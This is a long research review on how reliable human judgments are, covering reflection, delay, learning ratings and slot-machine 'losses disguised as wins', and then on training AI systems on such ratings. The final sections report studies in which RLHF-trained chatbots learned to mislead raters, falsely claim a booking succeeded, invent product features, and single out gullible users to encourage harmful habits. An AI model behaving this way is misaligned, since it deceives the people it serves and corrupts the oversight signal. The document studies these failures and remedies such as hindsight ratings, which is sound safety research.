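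One experiment with 43 students and some posters is limited evidence, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of it, although it fits with earlier work. In two studies in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), students rated strawberry jams or university courses. In both, students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with experts than those who didn't. But somebody who prefers a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake, which is why the later experiment measured the students' own satisfaction.

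*Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering* is the closest thing to a second test. In this 2013 experiment, 133 students each received one of five posters. Some thought carefully until they knew which they preferred, some let their minds wander until one came to mind, and the rest got a poster at random. There was no detectable difference in satisfaction between the first two groups, and both were more satisfied than the third. A separate group of 101 people had wrongly predicted that careful thinkers would be happier with their posters than mind-wanderers. However, the students did not write down any reasons, and they rated their posters immediately, at a point when Wilson's students were still content with theirs.

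*On making the right choice* found, in a replication with 399 people, that a few minutes of distraction led to no better decisions than deliberation. Some psychologists had claimed an advantage for distraction, but the paper's review of earlier studies found one only in small studies. The type of question seems to matter more. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons made judgments worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one.

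A defender of deliberation can also argue that the harm in Wilson's experiment fell mainly on students who had taken few art courses, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically reliable. People who know a subject well may find reasons that match what they care about. If so, Mara is fairly safe from this harm, because she has had friends all her life. Once she notices the missing reciprocity, she can also easily put it into words, so writing about Jonah could bring it out.

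One finding fits poorly with the explanation that analysing their reasons led students to choose the wrong poster. Students who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting seemed less pleased with it than the other students who chose one. These subgroups were tiny and self-selected, so the finding is not conclusive, but it leaves the explanation less secure than the main result.

Wilson and colleagues also use one of the three proposals, delay, to evaluate another, deliberation. They count the reasoned choice as worse because the students were less happy with it weeks later, which assumes that the later verdict is the better one. That seems right for a poster on a bedroom wall, but it is much less clear which verdict to trust when a companion has spent those weeks changing what Mara expects of a friend.

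### Philosophers in the wrong order

If practice at reflection protects people from irrelevant influences, professional philosophers should be well protected. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. Most people think it is acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one person, and wrong to push someone in front of it. But they tend to judge the diversion more harshly if they have just read about the push.

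Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order of the cases and the wording of a choice between two responses to a deadly disease. The wording gave either the number of people who would be saved or the equivalent number who would die. People are usually more willing to gamble when they read about deaths. Order and wording affected philosophers as much as other academics. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very issues, or had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no less affected. Making some participants wait before answering, and encouraging them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it, did not reduce the effects either.

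The two had found similar order effects in 2012, when the order of the cases also influenced which general moral principles philosophers later endorsed. That is more troubling than an unstable reaction to a trolley case, because people use principles to check their reactions. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested five biases in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022) and found that expert ethicists were subject to some of them but had a small advantage over laypeople in some cases.

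Being influenced by the order of cases is not always a mistake. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that people can learn something from the first case that bears on the second. For example, someone who has thought about pushing a man to his death may have noticed a real problem with diverting the trolley. This argument doesn't justify judging the disease case differently when its outcomes are described as lives saved rather than deaths, since both descriptions give the same information.

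A better reply is that Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested a weak kind of deliberation. Participants didn't have to write a justification or defend it against an opponent, and many people feel pulled both ways by the puzzles they were given. Mara also knows far more about her own evenings than anyone knows about a hypothetical trolley. The experiment is therefore evidence mostly against the first procedure, more time alone, which agrees with Schaekermann's finding about second looks. It also gives a company reason to doubt that the judgments it collects have the stability Rawls required of considered judgments, until it has asked its questions in more than one order.

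### Deliberation as training data

In March 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, published *A proposal for importing society's values*. He suggested recruiting small groups of citizens, like the citizens' assemblies some governments consult, and having them discuss questions about values with help from an AI assistant. Developers would record the discussions and train a language model on them. When a new question came up, the model would simulate how such a group might discuss it and produce the conclusion the simulated group reached.

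The simulation is needed because an assembly can't meet for every decision about how warm a chatbot should be. A group might spend a weekend discussing companion apps. A model trained on people's arguments as well as their votes would then extend the group's reasoning to cases it never considered, such as a widower who wants a chatbot to talk like his late wife. The model would still be predicting the outcome of a meeting that never took place, and a developer could test its predictions only by convening some real groups on new questions and comparing their verdicts with the model's.

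Citizens who have never met Mara can judge whether an app should encourage one-sided friendships, but they don't know what her evenings were like. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law, describes a method that starts from the individual instead. A language model interviews one person about examples of an AI agent's behaviour, asking what they think of each and why. A second language model then reads the whole conversation and uses it to score new behaviour as that person would. This second model acts as a reward model for one person, working from their words instead of a large set of ratings.

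In studies with 30 people, scores based on these reflective conversations were 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than scores from a similar system without the reflection, where accuracy means agreement with the participant's own judgments. This suggests that a fairly short interview contains information that a bare label leaves out. It doesn't show whether the participants judged any better after reflecting. If an interview led someone to a tidy but mistaken view, the scores might agree more closely with that person's judgments because a tidy view is easier to predict.

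### Who asks the questions?

Leaving Mara to decide what to deliberate about may not work. In *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 40 people wrote about a major decision, such as whether to have children, with a chatbot that did little except encourage detail. The researchers then coded how many kinds of consideration each person had raised and how far they had developed them. People thought they had reflected more broadly and deeply than the coding suggested, so asking raters to tick a box confirming that they have thought carefully is a weak safeguard.

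An interviewer can bring up what a person has missed, but it also influences what the person talks about. In a follow-up study, *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026), 128 people facing a big decision wrote down their thoughts and then discussed them with one of two AI interviewers. Both interviewers ran on the same language model, had the same aims and were supposed to offer no opinions. One kept track of which kinds of thought the person had neglected, such as feelings or past experience, and asked about those. The other kept no such record, and the people who talked to it ended up with similar reflections, full of analytical and explanatory language.

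Neither interviewer took a side, and the researchers did not ask anyone for a final decision, so we don't know whether either interviewer helped. But the second seems to have nudged a varied group of people towards the same analytical way of thinking, and Wilson's poster study gives us reason to doubt that this is harmless. A company that used such an interviewer with every rater might also mistake the resulting similarity for agreement.

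An interviewer that does take a side can have a larger effect. Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then questioned some of them about it, deliberately including five misleading questions. People who answered these questions in conversation with an AI chatbot formed about 1.7 times as many false memories as people who answered them in a survey. Mara's interviewer could mislead her by accident, and unlike in the study, there is no video to check her answers against.

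An interviewer could bring out the missing reciprocity by asking Mara what she and a friend from home had done for each other in the past year, and then asking the same about her and Jonah. She might remember driving her friend to hospital in the middle of the night, try to think of something similar with Jonah, and find nothing. The interviewer uses the same wording for both relationships and asks about events before feelings. Mara can still decide that she doesn't mind the lack of reciprocity.

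The interviewer could instead ask Mara whether it bothers her that Jonah will never need her. This points to the same fact but also suggests how she ought to feel about it. A company selling subscriptions could ask whether it isn't a relief to have a friend who never wants anything. In either transcript, Mara would seem to reach her own conclusion, and the verdict used to train a model would not indicate which question she had heard.

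Even the neutral version leads Mara a little, because asking about reciprocity implies that it matters. Asking just as neutrally how often each friend had been free to talk would make Jonah look very good. So the company should have an interviewer other than Jonah ask Mara what she values in a friend before raising any topics, then cover several topics in an order that varies from user to user.

The company can also measure how much the interviewer affects the answers by randomly assigning users to different wordings. Suppose 40 per cent of users withdraw their "yes, a real friend" after the neutral question, 60 per cent after the question about being bothered, and 15 per cent after the one about relief. The withdrawal rate then differs by 45 percentage points between the two leading questions, so a label collected with either one depends heavily on the wording. It would also help to ask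 people the neutral question about human friends they have trusted for years. If many of them also withdraw their yes, the question makes people doubt friendships in general, and Mara's doubts about Jonah are weaker evidence than they seemed.

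## How accurate are these judgments where the answer can be checked?

In learning and gambling, researchers can compare people's judgments with the truth and see whether a delay or a relevant fact makes them more accurate. A student who feels that she understands vaccines can take a test, and a slot machine logs exactly how often a player won. There is no such check when a company asks Mara about Jonah in three ways and gets three different answers.

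### Learning more and feeling it less

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly split students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups for two classes on different topics. Each student had one class as a polished lecture, in which the instructor solved the example problems, and the other as a session in which students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor went through the solutions. The handouts, slides and solutions for each topic were the same in both formats. After each class, students rated how strongly they agreed that they had learned a great deal, then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the course materials.

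The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If we picked one student at random from each kind of class, the student from the active class would have roughly a 63 per cent chance of scoring higher on the test, and the student from the lecture would have roughly a 65 per cent chance of feeling that she had learned more. A developer who trained an AI tutor on these ratings would be rewarding lecturing, even though students learned less from it.

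The students seem to have judged their learning by how smoothly the class went. Of the 17 whom Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Students took an effective instructor to be one who was clear, organised and smooth, and those who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more. Once the statistical model included that rating, the type of class no longer predicted how much they felt they had learned. Struggling with a problem before seeing the solution is probably part of what makes the active class work, so the frustration that lowered the ratings may have been a sign of learning.

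Ratings matched test scores somewhat better among students who already knew more physics. This may help explain the opposite result in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, where medical students felt they had learned more in the interactive sessions. They had all finished a degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better at judging their own learning. But medical students with stronger academic records were no different from the rest in this respect, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

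Students can misjudge what they learn from AI in much the same way. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had only books and notes, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems but 17 per cent worse on the exam, though they didn't think they had learned less. Students with the hint-giving version did about as well on the exam as those with only books and notes, but believed they had done better.

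Good teaching does not always feel worse. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. They also felt more engaged and motivated, although this doesn't measure how much they thought they had learned. Students may therefore rate a tutor highly whether it teaches very well or leaves them worse off than a textbook would.

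Deslauriers and colleagues also tried informing the raters. At the start of another physics course, the instructor spent 20 minutes explaining why active learning works and how a fluent lecture can mislead. By the end of the semester, over 65 per cent of students said their opinion of active learning had improved, and 75 per cent said the talk had helped. But there was no comparison group, and the instructor had told students which method was better. Students who took the instructor's word for this have a more accurate opinion of active learning, but they may be no better at telling which of two unfamiliar classes taught them more.

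Taking a whole course does not reliably correct the ratings either. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 per cent of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in lecture-based courses. These students were judging complete courses, so the novelty of group work should have worn off. But the two groups were different people taking different courses, and the percentages don't show which group learned more.

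### Producing an answer or recognizing it

Psychologists study the effect of delay more precisely by asking people to predict how well they will remember something, called a judgment of learning, and then testing them. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, a review from 2025, distinguishes accuracy about the overall score from accuracy in ranking items. Someone who expects to remember 70 per cent of the material and remembers 80 per cent is underconfident by ten points. She may still rank items well, giving higher ratings to those she will remember than to those she will forget. Ranking matters more for a reward model trained on choices between two options.

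Researchers usually score the ranking with a number called gamma. They pair each item the person later remembered with each item she forgot, leaving out pairs she had rated equally. Gamma is the share of the remaining pairs in which she had rated the remembered item higher, minus the share in which she had rated it lower. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

In 1991 Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky had people study pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "tree", and predict whether they would later recall the second word when they saw the first. When people made the prediction straight after studying a pair, gamma, a measure of how well the predictions ranked recalled pairs above forgotten ones, was about 0.38. Leaving out ties, this means they gave the recalled pair the higher rating in roughly 69 per cent of comparisons. When they made the prediction a few minutes later,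 gamma was about 0.90, or 95 per cent of comparisons, a larger improvement than most changes to a rating procedure produce.

The delay works because it makes people try to recall the answer. Immediately after studying "ocean–tree", a person still has "tree" in mind, so almost every pair feels well learned. A few minutes later, she sees "ocean" and either recalls the other word or doesn't. *When Memory and Metamemory Align* (Hughes and Thomas, 2022) describes extensive evidence that people who judge after a delay rely on what they can retrieve from long-term memory, which is generally the best guide to what they will remember later.

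Dunlosky and Nelson supported this explanation in 1992 by changing what people saw after the delay. Delayed predictions were much better than immediate ones when people saw only the first word, but not when they saw both words. The delay was the same, but people who saw "ocean" and "tree" together could recognize the answer and feel they had known it all along.

This complicates the earlier suggestion that a company should show people a record before asking for a second rating, as the browser extension BITE did. If a company shows the student her vaccine explanation again after a month, she will probably find it as clear as before and give it the same high rating. It would be better to first ask her to explain, without looking, why vaccinating one child can protect another. She can then reread the explanation and rate it, knowing how well she could answer.

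In *When Predictions Create Reality* (1992), Barbara Spellman and Robert Bjork objected that delayed judgments may be partly self-fulfilling. Someone who recalls "tree" after a few minutes gives the pair a high rating, and recalling it also strengthens her memory of the pair, while someone who fails gives a low rating and gets no such benefit. Some of the gain in accuracy would then come from a change in what people know rather than better insight into it. Students still benefit because they remember more, but researchers should not credit the whole improvement to better judgment.

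The benefit is also much less dependable with written passages, which are closer to what an AI tutor produces. In *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* (2023), people read short texts and judged after a delay how well they had learned particular terms. One group first spent about 20 seconds trying to recall each text. Their average gamma was 0.21, compared with 0.16 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups put only about six in ten pairs of items in the right order.

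Trying to recall a word pair is almost the same task as the later test. But a reader who tries to recall a passage may remember its general topic, conclude that she knows it, and then fail a question on one of its terms. If the student wants to use what she read about vaccines, the company should give her a new problem to solve instead of asking whether she can recall the explanation.

### When the test comes too early

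People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a real test. In *I remember it now, so I'll remember it later* (2024), people studied word pairs and predicted how well they would remember them later. Those who took a test straight after studying made less accurate predictions than those who took no test. They apparently assumed that they would remember a word in the long term if it was still fresh in their minds.

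Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, found a similar problem over a much longer period. They studied the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses. All introductory calculus students follow the same syllabus and sit the same exams, and the professors share the marking, so a generous marker can't raise their own students' grades much. The students must then take more advanced mathematics and engineering, even if they plan to major in the humanities. Carrell and West could therefore compare calculus professors' ratings with their students' results in calculus and in the later courses.

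Professors tended to get better ratings if their students did well in calculus itself (a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones), but worse ratings if their students did well in the later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in the later courses ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh in calculus results.

These ratings were related to marks on a real exam, so charm alone doesn't explain them. But the exam was the weaker guide to how well professors taught. Professors saw it in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have kept closely to what it covered, while more experienced ones taught a broader understanding that helped students later. They call this speculation. The effects on students were small. A professor one standard deviation better on either measure raised students' marks by about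 5 per cent of a standard deviation.

The students had known their professors for a whole course, so these were not snap judgments, but they had not yet taken the courses that would show them what they had missed. Their ratings might have been more accurate if they had been asked again after aeronautical engineering, provided they traced their difficulties there back to calculus instead of blaming the engineering professor.

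### Losses that sound like wins

Slot machines let us check judgments about at least one part of play. Modern machines let a player bet on several lines at once. If she bets 90 cents across nine lines and one line pays 40 cents, she has lost 50 cents, but the machine flashes and plays a jingle as it does for a real win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. The loss isn't hidden, because counters on the screen show the bet and the payout.

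In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013), 96 gamblers played 200 spins with sound and 200 without. Each set contained 28 real wins and 28 disguised losses. When asked how often they had won more than they bet, players said 36 times on average with sound and 33 without. Most preferred playing with sound. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 11 studies and found that players generally overestimated their winning by more when there were more disguised losses. But nine of the studies were Canadian, and Dixon's group at the University of Waterloo has done much of this work, so more results from elsewhere would be useful.

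Graydon (2017), in *The Player and The Machine*, tested whether explaining disguised losses would help players estimate how often they had won. Of 55 students who had hardly ever played a slot machine, 29 watched an animation of less than four minutes about disguised losses, and the other 26 watched one about the machine's stop button. Everyone then played 200 spins with 19 real wins and 46 disguised losses, and another 200 with the same number of wins but only four disguised losses. In the game with many disguised losses, students who had not seen the explanation estimated that they had won 46 times. Those who had seen the explanation estimated 24, and the difference from the true figure of 19 fell just short of statistical significance.

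Graydon thinks the uninformed players counted wrongly from the start, rather than misremembering a correct count. During practice spins before the game, 16 of the 26 had called the disguised losses gains, while none of the 29 who saw the explanation did. The uninformed players' average estimate of 46 wins is close to what this account predicts. If 16 of them counted every disguised loss as a win and the other ten counted none, the average would be 19 + 46 × 16/26, or about 47.

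If the mistake happens while people are playing, a delay is unlikely to correct it. Someone who mistook a losing spin for a win on Monday has no reason to remember it as a loss a month later. More experience did not help much. After all their spins, 15 of the 26 uninformed players still said they had gained credits on a disguised loss, although the researcher had shown them how to read the counters. They had lost only 180 of their 10,000 credits in each game, so they were unlikely to notice the mistake from their balance.

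The students also got the explanation before they played. Telling them afterwards might have worked less well, because they would have had to remember which jingles had accompanied losses across 200 spins. So a company that wants an informed rating may need to give people some facts before the experience, so that they can use them to notice what is happening. The explanation did not noticeably change how much the students enjoyed the games.

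One could also correct the signal itself. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) replaced the cheerful sounds on losses disguised as wins with negative ones. This made players respond to them more as losses and, though only in some conditions, lowered their estimates of how often they had won.

### What gamblers remember a month later

A direct comparison of information and delay would explain disguised losses to some players and have others wait a month before estimating their wins. Without such a study, the best evidence on delay comes from surveys of regular gamblers. For *Electronic Gaming Machine Consumers’ Understanding of Past & Future Spending*, Santos, Heirene and colleagues (2025) asked customers of a Sydney club how much they had won or lost on its machines over the past 30 days, and compared their answers with the club's records. Only 9 of 154 came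 within 10 per cent of the true result.

Some of the errors made gambling look worse than it was. While 69 people underestimated their losses, 47 overestimated them. Most people also reported winning less money than they had, possibly because they didn't count winnings that they put straight back into the machine. This doesn't conflict with the laboratory results, which were about how many spins people won, not how much money. But it suggests that what people remember after a month is often inaccurate, and a company can't fix this by adjusting everyone's answer in the same direction.

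Santos and colleagues also tried a modest form of deliberation. They asked about half the customers to estimate what they had spent and what they had won before giving the difference, expecting this to make the final figure more accurate. It had no detectable effect, perhaps because both estimates were wrong.

Results over longer periods seem even harder to recall. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* describes an earlier study of 2,259 online gamblers by Braverman and colleagues, in which 13 per cent accurately recalled their results for the past three months and 7 per cent for the past year. Over a year, gamblers have more time to forget their bets but also more bets to add up, so forgetting may not explain the whole difference. In either case, checking an account statement would help a gambler more than thinking harder.

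### From answer keys to Mara

Delay helped most in these studies when people had to attempt something they could fail at, such as recalling a word. BITE's users also tended to revise their ratings after checking an answer. Without such a test, waiting may leave the first impression unchanged, as it did for people who saw both words. The evidence is strong for word pairs but much weaker for gambling, where nobody has followed the same players' estimates over time. The calculus ratings suggest that a test can favour the wrong teacher if it comes too early or measures the wrong thing.

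A company could test Mara's predictions during the wait. In the first week, it could ask her to predict how often she will see her friends and how well she will sleep over the next month, then show her the results before asking about Jonah again. If she expected eight evenings out and had two, she would learn that the app may be replacing time with her friends. The company would also learn how well she predicts her own life, much as crowd-labelling researchers check raters on questions with known answers. She could still be mistaken about friendship, though, even if she predicted her sleep perfectly.

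Checking answers also leaves out much of what people want to know about how knowledge affects play. Graydon's informed players knew roughly how seldom they had won, but they found the games as exciting and enjoyable as the uninformed players did. When choosing a game for a final session, 45 per cent of the informed players and 54 per cent of the uninformed ones picked the one with many disguised losses, a difference that could be due to chance. The University of Waterloo's headline, *When new players learn slot-machine tricks, they avoid gambling addiction*, goes well beyond these findings, since the study did not follow anyone's gambling after the session.

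An hour of lights and music may have been worth a few cents to these students, however often they won. Or the jingles may still have influenced them, even though they knew exactly what the jingles meant. A correct count of wins is consistent with both explanations. The man with the 200-day streak on his phone game also knows his count, and that number is the reason he keeps opening the app.

Tests of knowledge are incomplete in a similar way. A student might answer twelve multiple-choice questions about vaccines correctly and still have no idea what to say to a worried neighbour. A developer could add a harder test, then another a year later, and some students who passed the earlier tests would fail each new one. But the scores wouldn't show which of these abilities amount to understanding, so the developer would still have to decide.

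## What happens when an AI system is trained to please these raters?

Training an AI system on ratings is much like giving the physics lecture in a thousand versions and keeping the one that students rate highest. Nobody did that with the lecture, and apart from the makers of slot machines, hardly anyone in those studies had tried to win people's approval by adjusting what they were judging. A judge who catches nearly every counterfeit in an experiment may therefore do much worse once a developer trains a system on her verdicts.

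### The best of a thousand candidates

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is to have a model write n candidate answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. Suppose each candidate independently has a probability q of being a counterfeit that the judge misses, and that she scores these counterfeits above everything else. The chance that none of the n candidates is such a counterfeit is (1 − q)^n, so the winner is a counterfeit with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n.

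| Share of missed counterfeits (q) | Candidates (n) | Chance that the winner is a counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 63% |

If q is 0.001, a developer who checks 300 ordinary answers will most likely find no missed counterfeits. But a judge choosing from a thousand candidates will pick a counterfeit more than half the time. Making the judge ten times better reduces that risk to 9.5 per cent, but it goes back up if there are also ten times as many candidates. Generating more candidates is usually much easier than improving a judge tenfold.

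The result depends heavily on the assumption that the counterfeits the judge misses score highest. There is some reason to expect this, because a real friend sometimes has to tell Mara that she was unfair to her sister, while an imitation can try to be likeable in every sentence. But if the judge scores missed counterfeits the same as genuine answers, the winner is a counterfeit only about 0.1 per cent of the time, however many candidates there are.

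The formula also assumes the candidates are independent. A model often writes the same answer in slightly different words, and if a thousand candidates amount to only 50 distinct attempts, the 63 per cent falls to about 5 per cent.

A developer can also search less hard, for example by picking at random among the candidates above a passing score. If half the candidates pass, the risk is 0.2 per cent, but the developer gives up whatever advantage the best answer had over an adequate one. RLHF usually includes a milder restraint, a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the original. But the formula holds q constant, whereas in RLHF, once a counterfeit has won, training makes similar answers more common, so the next round starts with a higher q.

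### Have models learned to fool people?

For a while, the best evidence that this happens with human judges was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave readers three minutes to judge each answer and programmers ten minutes to judge each program. After training, people accepted more of the models' output, although it was barely more likely to be correct. In one version of the story task, readers accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers, up from 47 per cent before training. Programmers accepted 48 per cent of faulty programs, up from 30 per cent. The programs had become harder to read, and they often passed the few tests people wrote for them. Programmers spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training,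 so they had not simply become careless.

The story result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reported serious problems after reviewing the code. The reward model had no access to the stories, so it could reward answers only for sounding convincing, not for being right. The model answering the questions received only the opening of each story, which left about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

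They also tried the newer model with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, but some other change had already stopped accuracy from falling. The re-analysis covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judging. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problems cut short. Wen and colleagues responded that real raters also judge without reading everything, which is true but doesn't justify training a model on questions it couldn't answer.

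Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their result is encouraging for informed judgment. Once the reward model could compare an answer with the story, answering correctly was apparently an easier way to score well than giving a wrong answer that sounded convincing.

Experiments with simulated users have produced worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. A rater who could see the error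 message would easily catch the first response and might catch the second.

In another task, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, but only some rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Even when just 2 per cent did, the chatbot learned to recognize those users and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had written user descriptions that hinted at who was gullible, so real users would be harder to pick out. Still, any developer who replaces millions of clicks with a small panel of careful judges risks missing this behaviour, because a random panel of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2 per cent of users.

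Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by mixing in safety training and by using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some tasks, but in others the chatbot learned to manipulate more subtly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect the manipulative models.

Evidence from real users is less direct. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave potentially disempowering conversations above-average approval across all the types of distortion they measured. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a safer reply to the same message.

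### Replacing prediction with hindsight

Liang and colleagues trace part of the problem to raters' predictions of how advice will turn out, which rely on what the AI has just told them. Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

They describe the difference with two quantities. The foresight value is what the rater expects to gain, judged by her own beliefs:

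V(foresight) = the average of U(s, z; θ), with each s weighted by b(s | z)

s is a possible state of the world, such as the television she is about to buy having 8K resolution, and z is her state of mind after the conversation. b(s | z) is how likely she now thinks each state is. U is how much she can expect to benefit from then on, given the state, what she will do, and her preferences θ. An AI can raise this value by making good outcomes seem more likely to her, without improving anything.

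The hindsight value takes the probabilities from somewhere else:

V(hindsight) = the average of U(s, z; θ), with each s weighted by P(s | w)

P(s | w) comes from a world model, which uses its own information w to predict what happens. The developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so nothing the AI told the rater can affect the prediction. The rater's state of mind z stays in the formula because it still affects what she does, including which television she buys.

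Suppose a television with 8K is worth +1 to her and a television without it is worth −1. If a chatbot has convinced her there is a 90 per cent chance that a television has 8K, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chance is 20 per cent according to the world model, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Training on the foresight value rewards the chatbot for convincing her, while training on the hindsight value penalizes it.

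The world model does not have to be very accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes are harmless in one important respect, because the AI cannot increase them by changing what it says to the rater. When they used the small model they were training as the world model, the results were only slightly worse than with a much larger one.

### The shopping experiment

In the main test, a customer chose among three products and had one requirement, such as 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,860 when a $1,438 television met the requirement scored 0.77.

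A large language model played the customer, the rater and the world model. The customer talked to the chatbot and made a choice, the world model supplied the outcome, and the rater compared two such episodes. The rest of the training was the same as in ordinary RLHF. With immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim features the products didn't have. In one set of runs, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average true score was −0.71. With simulated hindsight, the average true score was +0.18.

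Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Each person had a requirement to meet, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, as a measure of regret.

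| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People first rated the two chatbots almost identically, so a company that ran the usual satisfaction survey would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. After people learned one fact, their ratings of the two differed by more than a point. This is the clearest evidence so far that changing when raters judge, and what they know, can improve a trained system as well as its ratings.

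It is also a very favourable case. The typical participant finished in just under five minutes, so the "hindsight" came moments after the purchase. The researchers gave participants a requirement to shop for, and nobody had to live with the television. Most importantly, the truth could be stated in one sentence that nobody would dispute, which is not possible for Mara's question of whether Jonah has been a friend.

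Liang and colleagues report a failure that is especially relevant to Mara. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained on hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only one that had them, although a $770 model had them too. The customer would get home, find that the racks adjusted, and be satisfied. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to partial hindsight, which covers only the product the customer bought. They also trained chatbots with oracle hindsight, in which the rater learns everything, including the details of the products the customer didn't buy. Mara's equivalent of the cheaper dishwasher is the climbing club she never joined, and she can't look up what those evenings would have been like.

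### Simulating a winter

Separating the conversation from the world model works because nothing a chatbot says can change a television's resolution. But Jonah's messages can change how Mara's winter goes. A world model that isn't given the messages can't predict how they will affect her friendships, and if it is given them, they can influence its prediction. A message such as "You should call Priya this weekend!" might lead it to predict a lively social life even if Mara never makes the call. Training would then favour messages that sound good for friendships, which is the original problem with a model in place of the rater.

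A developer could reduce this risk by training the world model on records of what happened to earlier users, then checking its predictions against new records, which would take at least one real winter to collect. Liang and colleagues say that their method may need to become more adaptive for long, complicated chains of events.

Waiting for the real outcome avoids relying on a simulator and can reveal harms that nobody thought to simulate. But it also gives the AI a chance to influence the rater between the conversation and the rating, which a simulation does not. If the company asks Mara in the spring about her first week with Jonah, she will have spent her evenings with him all winter. He may have sympathized whenever she complained about a friend, or reminded her how much he had helped. If users who received such messages gave higher ratings in the spring, and the company trains on those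 ratings, Jonah's successors will send more of these messages, even if nobody planned it.

One task that Williams and colleagues designed resembles this on a small scale. A simulated user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then acted on the decision and returned to the conversation. Users who went ahead had a pleasant experience and rated the chatbot's later messages more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because they built in the pleasant experience. Still, it shows that training can raise a later rating by changing what the user does before giving it.

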